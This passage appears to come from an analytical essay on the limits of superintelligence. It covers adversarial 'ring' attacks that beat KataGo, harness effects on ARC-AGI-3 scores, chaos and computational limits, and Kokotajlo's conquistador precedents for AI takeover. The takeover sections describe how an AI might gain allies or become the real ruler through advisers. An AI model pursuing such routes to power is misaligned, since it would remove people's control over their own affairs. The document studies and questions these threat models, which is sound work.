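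Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo, which had practised against the rings for longer, and two fixes of their own. For the first, they trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the second, they built a new program around a different kind of neural network, a *vision transformer*, in case the fault lay in how KataGo's network processes the board. No network of that kind had played Go at a professional level before. They then trained a new attacker against each program.

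| Program | Positions examined per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four of these attackers used some version of the ring. Humans find the versions much alike and about equally easy to deal with, but KataGo kept losing to new ones after it had learned to stop earlier ones. In a different kind of attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't take one back because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack beat KataGo's December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions a move, but it worked less well with more search.

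KataGo's developer had suggested that its network judged whether stones were safe by looking at small areas of the board, which would go wrong with a large ring. The vision transformer's failure rules out this explanation, because that network processes the board differently and has the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that the weakness comes from the practice games. A program that only plays itself encounters only the strategies it tries, so if neither side tries to build a trap around a ring, neither learns to avoid one.

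The repairs did help somewhat. One attacker beat the program from the arms race in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions a move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096, so in that case more search was a good defence. During the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to beat them. A program trained against enough attacks might eventually have no weaknesses that anyone could find with a practical amount of computation, but nobody had built such a program by mid-2024.

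This result is a good reason to think a superhuman system may have weaknesses, but a much weaker reason to expect people to find them in time. The attackers had a copy of KataGo to practise on, thousands of processor-days of computing, and an opponent that never learned from a defeat. Someone fighting a hostile machine might have none of these, and might get only one attempt. Go players had also used KataGo for about three years, many of them to study their own games, without discovering the trap, which another machine found.

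This weakness also puts people at risk, because anyone who relies on a powerful AI system for defence has to worry that a much weaker one could learn to beat it. Tseng and colleagues point out that image-recognition systems and language models can also fail badly when someone chooses the input to make them fail, so the weakness is unlikely to be unique to Go. Wang and colleagues allow, however, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

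### Systems that do many things

A language model tests whether skill in one task carries over to others much better than a chess engine does, because the same trained network writes programs, proves theorems, translates letters and plays games. A single score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index is a useful summary only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others.

But this is a correlation, like the one between chess and IQ. Learning to program might make a model better at mathematics, or a developer with more computing power and better data might improve the two skills separately. Both probably happen. To tell them apart, researchers would need an experiment like the one with chess lessons, comparing a model trained on one subject with a model trained on something else using the same amount of computation. The distinction may not matter much for forecasting what the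 next model will be able to do, but it matters a great deal for skills that developers can't train directly, such as running a country, because only real transfer would improve those.

Models' abilities are also uneven in ways that people's usually aren't. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. But the model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games.

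ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how well AI systems learn new things. Each game is played on a small two-dimensional grid without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions they needed. A player's score depends on both finishing the levels and how efficiently it does so compared with those people. Because the games are new to the player, they come closer to measuring transfer than an exam in a subject the model has studied.

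### Two scores for one model

Sol scored low partly because of the *harness*, the software that shows the model each screen, passes its moves to the game and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest part of the game's record once the record grew past 175,000 characters. Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

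OpenAI changed two settings in the software around Sol. One kept Sol's reasoning, and the other summarized the oldest part of the record instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, so the two settings accounted for about 25 of the 35 points between Sol's original score and an average person's, leaving a gap of about ten points.

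OpenAI sells the model and had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize has since found an even larger effect. In September 2026 it tested a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on games it doesn't publish. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets the model keep any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features designed by the model's developer, including the stored reasoning. "Effort" in the table is a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

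| Effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model got the best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. Astra did much better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, and the adapter also cost less.

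OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the higher figure for this test, 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes many reports, including one by The Next Web itself, for comparing that figure with Sol's 7.8%. Sol was tested with the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

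The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them alike. Astra's higher score is more relevant to what people can do with it, or how it could harm them, because anyone who wanted results would let it keep its memory, which the Standard harness erases after every move. A person who forgot their plans every few seconds would also do badly at puzzle games, but we wouldn't conclude that they were bad at puzzles.

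The same caution applies to low scores in general. Before July 2026, someone could have cited these games as a plain example of something ordinary people could do and language models couldn't. Much of the gap came from a fault in the test conditions, and a new model closed the rest within weeks. ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even when they solved a game, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of the levels.

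ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra can learn anything a human can. The games, like chess, have fixed rules and definite goals, and the real world often has neither. Unlike in chess, a player has to discover the rules.

### What chess can tell us about general systems

Chess engines have been better than people for decades, with little wider effect. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford notes that more people play chess than ever. They have also got better at it. Taken alone, this case would suggest that superhuman machines are good teachers, since the share of professionals' moves that match an engine's choice rises faster among players born after about 1980, who were young enough to learn with a strong program at home.

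Stockfish hasn't taken control of anything because it can only choose chess moves. That shouldn't reassure us about a system that can write software and talk to people. Stockfish's narrowness also means that its victories over grandmasters aren't evidence that a general system would defeat a government. Chess does show that human ability isn't a natural limit, and that a machine can have silly weaknesses and still win nearly all the time. But a chess engine has only one skill, so it can't show whether different skills develop together in a machine.

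A general system may not need much skill to transfer between tasks if it can use programs made for each one. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs, Astra built a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to fight, and a third to predict where the patrols would go. Astra could also use a program to play chess. Stockfish is free, and a language model that can run programs can use it to choose every move, so the model can play better than any human without being good at chess itself.

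A general system can use a program to gain any skill that somebody has already put into one, or that the system can put into one and test. No such program exists for winning over a parliament or keeping an ally, so the system would have to rely on what it had learned from other tasks. We can't tell from a chess rating how much of that would carry over.

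## What no mind could predict or compute

Even a system whose skills carried over to every task would find some tasks impossible. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that no machine could come close to this, however much computing power it had. The main reason it gives is chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so a small error in measuring the present becomes a large error in predicting the future.

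### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger's example, on a page by the research group AI Impacts, is a simplified game of pinball. Three discs, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 centimetres between them. A ball bounces from disc to disc without friction, and the player tries to keep it among the discs as long as possible.

Suppose the ball starts slightly to one side of where you meant it to. It meets the curved edge of the disc at a slightly different angle, and the bounce doubles the difference. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, it is further off course. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least

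2 × gap / radius = 2 × 5 / 2 = 5

An error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, therefore grows in 12 bounces to

10^-10 × 5^12 ≈ 0.024 metres

or 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disc, so a ball that you expected to hit the middle of one might miss it completely.

In general, the number of bounces you can predict is

log(largest error you can tolerate / starting error) / log(growth per bounce)

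The same formula works for systems that change continuously, with days or seconds in place of bounces. Because the starting error is inside a logarithm, better measurement helps very slowly. If you can tolerate an error of 2 centimetres, the formula gives:

| Starting error | Bounces you can predict |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| A thousandth of that | 7.6 |
| A millionth of that (an atom's width) | 11.9 |

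Each thousandfold improvement adds log(1000) / log(5), or about 4.3 bounces.

AI Impacts adds that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out locating the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit seems too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, a rough calculation gives a limit about ten million times smaller. But this correction raises the maximum number of predictable bounces only from 12 to about 22.

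Tiny outside influences can also make a system unpredictable. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on the limits of superintelligence, cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would make the paths of gas molecules in a box unpredictable after about fifty collisions. With perfect billiard balls, the gravity of people standing near the table is enough after six or seven collisions. A machine would have to track the people as well to predict the balls' paths for longer.

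### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The limit in the pinball game follows from geometry, so it holds for any player who can only launch the ball and watch. The limit for weather forecasts is much less certain. *The Physics of Climate Variability and Climate Change* (2019) puts the theoretical limit for detailed forecasts at 10 to 15 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual figure of two weeks to 1966, when Jule Charney and his colleagues found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

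If errors always doubled every five days, better measurement could push the limit back a long way. A thousandfold smaller starting error would take ten more doublings to grow back, which is fifty more days of forecast. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think this wouldn't work. Small features of the atmosphere, such as gusts, change much faster than large ones, such as storms, and errors in the small features spread to the large ones. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that errors in the largest weather systems need a week to ruin a forecast. Errors in features half that size need half a week to spread to the largest ones, errors in features half as large again need a quarter of a week, and so on. However fine the detail in your measurements, the forecast then lasts no longer than

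1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 weeks

Meteorologists call this the real butterfly effect. It is a stricter limit than the one in pinball, where a better measurement always lets us predict a few more bounces.

Vonich and Hakim challenged it with GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from decades of weather records. They took the recorded state of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020, ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and calculated how to change the starting data to improve the forecast. They repeated this many times with gradually longer forecasts. Over 732 starting times, the changes cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% every time. In 61 cases they extended further, the forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. The changes to the data were no larger than the usual errors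 in weather records.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting data required knowing the next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such data exist. Even this is uncertain, because their changes to the starting data might have compensated for faults in GraphCast as well as correcting errors in the data. When they gave the same changed data to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error fell most on the fourth day, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day.

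To find out how much of the improvement came from better data, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, tried adjusting GraphCast itself. They used 36 starting dates from 2017:

| What they adjusted | Reduction in error over ten days |
|---|---|
| Starting data only | 79% |
| GraphCast only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| GraphCast only, with a separate correction for each day | 87% |

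Correcting the model worked about as well as correcting the data, so we can't tell from the improvement alone which was at fault. The 87% is a warning sign, because a new correction every day can easily fit the model to one stretch of weather without fixing any real error. Vonich and Hakim write that this makes them less sure their 30-day forecasts show a longer natural limit.

AI weather models may also be a poor guide to how predictable the real atmosphere is. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that these models don't reproduce the real butterfly effect, and think the reason is that their training data leave out small, fast changes. Some can even run the weather backwards with fair accuracy for six and a half days, which friction and mixing should make practically impossible. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward a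 day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The hourly version, whose training data contain faster changes, gave them for only 2.0 days, and its small errors grew in a way much closer to what Lorenz's theory predicts. (The hourly version also takes 24 steps a day, each of which can add error, so the comparison isn't clean.) In a small artificial system where Hassanzadeh and colleagues controlled the data, errors in models given only the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than errors in the system itself.

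Vonich and Hakim's best argument is that their forecasts matched the real atmosphere rather than another run of GraphCast. They think errors in small features may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz's theory implies. They may be right, but the doubts about fitting apply directly to this claim.

Errors in a weather forecast are known to grow, but the two-week limit on forecasts is an estimate based on models, and estimates have varied. Vonich and Hakim cite one of about 15 days for the middle latitudes if starting errors fell to a tenth of their present size, and another of more than 20 days for the tropics. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI forecasting, argues that the usual limit applies to predicting the whole state of the atmosphere, and that forecasts of its slower-changing features can last longer. A superintelligence might therefore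 predict a large storm three or four weeks ahead. None of these results suggests that it could forecast the weather for a particular day next year.

Chaos often leaves averages predictable even when single events aren't, so a superintelligence could still predict that July will probably be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson expect that it could be better than people at finding such patterns, but they add that in some chaotic systems the averages themselves change unpredictably.

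### Searching for a key

Other questions have a definite answer that nobody can find in time, even with perfect information. To read an encrypted message without the key, a computer can try every possible key until one works. A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. With a thousand times more computing power, a computer could search keys only about ten bits longer in the same time, because 2^10 is 1,024. The table shows how long it takes to try every key at a trillion keys a second, and at a thousand times that speed.

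| Length of key | A trillion keys a second | A thousand times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 20 hours | 72 seconds |
| 66 bits | 2.3 years | 20 hours |
| 76 bits | 2,400 years | 2.4 years |
| 128 bits | 10^19 years | 10^16 years |

The table assumes that the computer has to try the keys one by one, but a cleverer method might exist. In many problems like this, a proposed answer is easy to check but seems very hard to find, and mathematicians haven't proved that finding one must be hard. The best-known version of the question, whether P equals NP, has been open since the 1970s. *The Structure of Opacity* says that "no shortcut known" is usually "a status, not a verdict". A superintelligence would be better than people at looking for shortcuts, but would find one only if it existed.

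The technology writer Ramez Naam used this kind of hardness to argue against an intelligence explosion. Suppose that designing a mind twice as intelligent takes four times as much work, and that people have built a machine twice as intelligent as themselves. Naam calculated that any machine it designed would be only 70% as intelligent as itself. On these assumptions, the new machine should instead be √2 times as intelligent, because its designer can do twice the work that people did in the same time. The gains still shrink. If people score 1 and the first machine scores 2, the later ones score about 2.8, 3.4 and 3.7, and none reaches 4.

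In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern replies that Naam holds the machine's resources fixed, although a capable machine could get more computers. More broadly, he argues that hardness theorems are mostly about finding the exact answer in the worst case, and that in practice people seldom need an exact answer or a method that handles the worst case.

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Every known method that guarantees the exact answer can become impractically slow as the list grows. Yet by 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, and a delivery company would gain almost nothing by closing that gap. Similarly, nobody can work out the true value of the starting position in chess, but *The Structure of Opacity* describes a DeepMind network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations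 and reached a blitz rating of nearly 2900 on Lichess without looking ahead. It was still weaker than Stockfish, so looking ahead was still useful.

It may also be possible to swap a hard problem for an easier one. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly doesn't need better vision if somebody paints lines on the floor for it to follow. Gwern's best example is computer security. A 128-bit key is safe from a brute-force search, but an attacker may still be able to get it from the person who keeps it on a laptop. America's National Security Agency has largely got round strong ciphers without breaking them, by intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, tapping cables that carried unencrypted data, and stealing keys.

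A reader in *Complexity no bar to AI*, a forum discussion of the essay, reasonably objects that theoretical hardness is still a decent guide to what is hard in practice, especially if it applies to approximate answers in typical cases. Approximation helps with delivery routes because a slightly longer route is nearly as good, but a cipher key with one wrong bit out of 128 won't decrypt the message. Hardness therefore limits a machine that has to crack a well-made cipher directly much more than one that only has to plan deliveries better than its competitors.

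Gwern also argues that even small leads can have large consequences. Suppose one side wins 55% of its contests with another, and the results are independent. The stronger side would have about an 84% chance of winning most of 101 contests, and a better than 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,001. Real contests are rarely this simple, because the losing side may learn from its defeats or run out of resources.

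Computational hardness doesn't favour people over machines, because the same limits plausibly apply to brains, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out in a passage Gwern quotes. Aaronson writes that robots wouldn't have to solve every hard problem to defeat humanity, and that "they'd merely need to be smarter than us".

### How fast a computer could be

Physics limits computing power itself. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that erasing one bit of information must give off a minimum amount of heat:

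k × T × ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this comes to about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 simple arithmetic operations a second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10^-13 joules for each. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, the chip would be using over 200,000 times the minimum. (A computer that never erased anything could in principle use less.)

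AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) reports an estimate that Landauer's limit would allow 10^22 to 10^23 operations a second on the energy the human brain uses. That is at least 100,000 times Bostrom's estimate of what the brain does, so brains don't seem to be near the limit.

Energy also limits speed. The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, uses a theorem that a system with energy *E* can perform at most

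2E / πħ

operations a second, where *ħ* is a very small constant from quantum mechanics. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* applies this to a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" that turns all its mass into energy for computing. It would do about 5 × 10^50 operations a second, at a temperature of a billion degrees. Nobody has any idea how to build one. The limit is about 5 × 10^35 times the speed of the H100, a gap of nearly 119 doublings, so at one doubling a year computers would take more than a century to reach it.

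Some problems would take even this computer too long to solve. If it tried one key per operation, it would run through every 128-bit key in far less than a billionth of a second, but running through every 256-bit key would take about 7 × 10^18 years. According to *Symmetries in evolving space time from present to prior universes*, Lloyd's limit for all the computation in the history of the universe is about 10^120 operations, which is fewer than the number of 400-bit keys.

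These limits are good evidence that no machine could compute everything, but they give little reason to doubt that machines could outthink people. Physics allows computers enormously faster than today's, and engineering and cost will restrict them long before physical limits do.

### Predicting and controlling

Heninger and Johnson accept that many tasks leave a lot of room above human ability. But they argue that unlimited intelligence wouldn't bring unlimited skill, because some plans require predictions that nobody can make.

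AI Impacts gives an example of a plan this rules out. In stories about superintelligence, a machine locked in a box sometimes says something that changes your tone of voice when you talk to the next person you meet. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, and ends with the machine's factories killing everyone. Such a chain will include a chaotic system whose outcome the machine can't predict. If the machine can make only one small intervention at the start, its plan will almost certainly fail.

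A limit on what the machine can predict doesn't necessarily stop it from making a plan that works, as AI Impacts concedes and the pinball example shows. Expert players catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and aim for a ramp that scores well and brings the ball back. They get very high scores without trying to predict twelve bounces, because they keep the ball out of the parts of the table where its path is chaotic.

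A player who could act during the game would need even less foresight. Suppose a machine can see the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it precisely after every bounce. The error grows to half a millimetre over one bounce, the machine corrects it, and the next bounce starts again from a tenth. The machine could keep the ball between the discs for hours by predicting only one bounce ahead, even though it would lose track of the ball after about three bounces without the nudges. Gwern cites a similar remark attributed to John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

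But control, unlike prediction, requires a machine to keep monitoring the system and to be able to act each time the error grows. AI Impacts notes that people can influence the weather a little by seeding clouds, but anyone who wanted to steer it would have to adjust their efforts every day. A machine that runs a power grid can correct its mistakes as they appear, while one without access to the grid would have to get everything right in advance. Unlike the discs in a pinball game, people can also take the controls away. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that much depends on what we allow AI systems to operate.

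Heninger and Johnson think chaos may also protect people from manipulation. Single neurons and small groups of them can behave chaotically, and AI Impacts estimates that small errors in predicting their activity grow in less than a second. If so, a machine couldn't copy your brain, try a thousand arguments on the copy, and pick the one certain to work on you. But a good salesman doesn't need a copy of your brain, because he relies on what usually works on people like you. A machine could learn that from far more conversations than any salesman has. Chaos makes perfect control of a person very unlikely, but we can't infer from it how good a machine could be at ordinary persuasion.

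Barak and Edelman rely on unpredictability when they argue that people with AI tools could hold their own against an AI with long-range goals. AI Impacts accepts that chaos narrows the gap between people and AI, but thinks people are unlikely to keep up, because they are bad at many things that aren't chaotic and intelligence helps somewhat even with things that are.

Chaos, computational hardness and physics together rule out an omnipotent machine, and probably an optimal one in any complicated setting. They don't rule out a machine far superior to people, because people face the same limits. In the pinball game, a person who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict three bounces, and a machine with atomic precision can predict nearly twelve. Neither can predict thirty, but the machine is much the better player. A low limit on performance stops machines from far surpassing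 people only at tasks where people are already close to that limit, and nobody has shown that they are close in hacking, engineering or military planning.

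## What history shows about intelligence and dominance

Physics and mathematics allow for machines far more capable than people, but we can't use them to determine whether such machines would end up in control. The closest thing to direct evidence is past cases where one group came to dominate another. Writers on AI usually cite human dominance over other animals and the conquest of large empires by a few hundred Europeans.

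### People and gorillas

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls Bostrom's comparison the gorilla problem. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but people decide what happens to them. Russell asks whether people could keep control of their future alongside machines more intelligent than they are.

People may dominate gorillas because they accumulate knowledge, with each generation learning most of what the last one knew and adding a little. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich set out this explanation in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). It rivals the usual explanation, that one person is more intelligent than one gorilla. Grace imagines a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American's advantage comes from other people's discoveries, and from belonging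 to a much larger and better organised society.

Human brains have changed little since everyone lived by hunting and gathering, but human power has grown enormously, so better brains can't explain the growth. Barak and Edelman similarly think that Newton's advantage over Archimedes came from being born later.

A simple calculation shows how much passing on knowledge could matter. Suppose each generation invents 10 new techniques and forgets some share of the old ones. The stock of knowledge stops growing when the losses equal the gains, at

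new techniques / share lost

If each generation invents 10 techniques and loses 10% of what it knows, the stock levels off at 10 / 0.1 = 100 techniques. Making everyone twice as inventive raises that to 200. Cutting the losses to 1% instead raises it to 1,000. A species whose members were only slightly cleverer than their relatives but much better at learning from one another could therefore end up far ahead.

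### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 105 German children, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. They wanted to find out whether people are better than apes at everything or mainly at learning from others. The children were two and a half, old enough to talk but too young for school to have taught them much. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

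| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world, average | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes and tools | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social world, average | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning by watching | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Reading others' intentions and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

The children were no better than chimpanzees at physical problems but about twice as good at social ones. Scientific American's *Human Toddlers Trump Apes on Social Skills* describes one test of learning by watching, in which an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube. The children copied her, while the apes mostly bit, scratched and hit the tube.

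This is good evidence that young children have a special talent for learning from others, but weaker evidence that their general reasoning is no better than a chimpanzee's. The tie on causes and tools depends on a single trial in which chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to reach a reward (74% against 23%). On the other three tasks in that group, such as working out from a noise where a reward was hidden, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the special human ability might be a broader ability to understand causes nobody can see, such as other people's thoughts.

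The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in reasoning. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as the apes, which have much larger brains. The psychologist David Premack, quoted in Scientific American, thinks the real difference between people and animals is that people can apply an ability to many goals, while an animal's ability serves one narrow goal.

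A second experiment used problems that build on each other. In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) gave groups of three- and four-year-old children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages. Sliding a door released a poor reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to a better one, and turning a dial gave access to the best.

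Only one of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage in 30 hours, and no capuchin did in 53. Fifteen of 35 children reached it in two and a half hours. The children told each other what to do ("push that button there"), copied each other, and gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. All fifteen who reached the last stage had at least one kind of support from other children, who taught them, gave them stickers, or showed them moves that they copied. Seven of the eight children who solved nothing had no such support.

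Dean and colleagues concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity made the difference. But Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues later found, in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, that children given the box on their own could reach the last stage without help. Almost no chimpanzee solves the puzzle even in a group, so some of the difference must lie in what each individual can do or is motivated to try. Chimpanzees may also have been less generous because they were working for food. A researcher quoted in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't* wonders whether the children would have shared as readily if the reward had been candy.

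The two explanations of human success are largely compatible. Human groups accumulate knowledge because individual humans, unlike gorillas, have minds that can learn it. The difference between individual minds therefore matters, but most of its effect took thousands of generations and a great many people to appear.

### Machines that learn from one another

If people became dominant through individual intelligence, a machine would need to be much more intelligent than a person to become dominant the same way. But people may have become dominant through accumulated knowledge instead. In that case, a machine no more intelligent than a person would start with almost no knowledge of its own, and Grace concludes that we shouldn't expect it to achieve much more than a genius in the Stone Age unless it can use what society already knows.

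Machines can do that well, because language models have already learned from a great deal of human writing and developers can copy them exactly. In the calculation above, the share lost falls to almost zero, so the stock of knowledge can grow enormously before it levels off. Grace's best guess is that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating with each other. The cultural explanation thus makes a large population of ordinary machines look more formidable, although people often use it to play down the danger from a clever machine.

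However, copying a program doesn't combine what two copies learn afterwards. They have to exchange notes, or a developer has to train a new version on what both have learned. People also lose much less knowledge than they did before writing existed, so machines' advantage over us in preserving knowledge is smaller than ours over gorillas. And some knowledge isn't in any text. People pick up habits by working beside each other, and a factory's owner benefits from know-how that nobody there has recorded.

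Using society's knowledge also requires other people's cooperation. Grace points out that what a person can do depends on having a job, legal rights and other people's attention, and that people may not give these to machines. If a company owns an AI system and sells its work, customers get the discoveries and the company gets the money, so the system may add a great deal to human knowledge without gaining any power.

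### Three conquests

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo challenges the idea that a machine would need to be stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. He points to three conquistadors who each defeated much larger powers within a few years.

| Commander | Own soldiers | Allies | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, landing in Mexico, 1519 | About 500 | None yet | The Aztec Empire, with several million people |
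| Cortés, final siege, 1521 | About 1,000 | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 warriors |
| Francisco Pizarro, Peru, 1532 | 168 | Later, some Inca generals and their forces | The Inca Empire, larger than the Aztec |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, Indian Ocean, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Various local forces | Several rich states around the ocean |

Cortés marched to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. When the Aztecs rebelled, he escaped with heavy losses, gathered allies, and came back to besiege the city. Pizarro promised another emperor that he would come in peace, then ambushed the emperor's attendants and captured him. Albuquerque seized for Portugal the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean.

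Kokotajlo draws four conclusions from these cases. A small force can sometimes conquer a large region with very few resources, with only slightly better technology and strategy, with little prior knowledge of the place, and while its members quarrel among themselves. Cortés was disobeying orders and had to fight another Spanish army, and Pizarro's men later fought each other in a civil war. Kokotajlo infers that an AI might be able to take over without fantastic new weapons or the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

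In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process of getting people to obey you. The conqueror wins a small fight, gains allies from it, and uses them in the next one. The chess handicap games differ in an important way, because the side with less material can't recruit its opponent's pieces. Shogi would be a better model, because players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

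### The people who fought with Cortés

Historians agree that allies were important, but many object to treating the result as a Spanish achievement. Oxford University Press's *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021) puts the Spanish share of the besieging army at less than 1%, which roughly matches the 0.5% to 1.2% implied by Kokotajlo's figures. Most of the rest were Nahuas, like the Aztecs themselves, and many were subjects of the empire.

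Cortés had relied on local allies long before the siege. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, added 10,000 to 20,000 warriors to his original 500, according to Learn (2021) in *The Fall of the Aztec Empire*. So even then, at least 95% of the combined force was local. The archaeologist David Carballo, whom Learn interviewed, thinks the Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as one more force that could help them get what they wanted. The historian Matthew Restall sees the conquest as in many ways a civil war, according to the summary in Publishers Weekly's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

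The Spaniards' allies could also leave. In late June 1521 the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards in one battle, then captured and executed 68 others, about a tenth of the company. Tens of thousands of allied warriors went home, and returned in July when the defenders were losing. When the city surrendered in August, the thousand or so Spaniards were far from controlling Mexico. Two local powers, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco, were ready to dominate the region, and the wars of conquest continued for another 26 years.

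These facts count against the idea that 500 men defeated an empire, but they support Kokotajlo's view that conquest depends mostly on gaining allies. The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons to use the Spaniards against an old enemy, and the plan worked. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of their allies as well. Kokotajlo imagines that people with AI advisers could similarly defeat people without them, and that the advisers would gradually become the real rulers. The danger would then come from AI advisers that each side thought it was using.

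The history also suggests a defence. Cortés depended on his allies' warriors for the whole siege, and they could have stopped him by refusing to fight. People could stop a machine in the same way for as long as it needed their soldiers, factories or permissions. The Spaniards had a steady supply of new settlers, and Kokotajlo thinks disease later made it much harder for the local population to compete with European settlers elsewhere in the Americas.

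### Disease, steel and experience

Smallpox reached Mexico during the war and killed people on all sides. According to EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans*, Cortés's ships probably did not bring it, since the disease develops within a week or two and no written record mentions it among his crew. Many Spaniards were probably immune because smallpox was common in Spain.

Kokotajlo argues that disease had fairly little to do with Cortés's victory, because it arrived after Cortés had reached the capital and taken the emperor hostage, it killed his allies too, and he still had to fight a huge army. Those are fair points, but even with equal exposure, disease did more harm to the defenders, who were starving in a city under siege, while most of the attackers had homes to go back to. In Peru, Pizarro arrived during both a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo allows that, if disease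 was important, the lesson might be that a moderate advantage is enough to win during general chaos.

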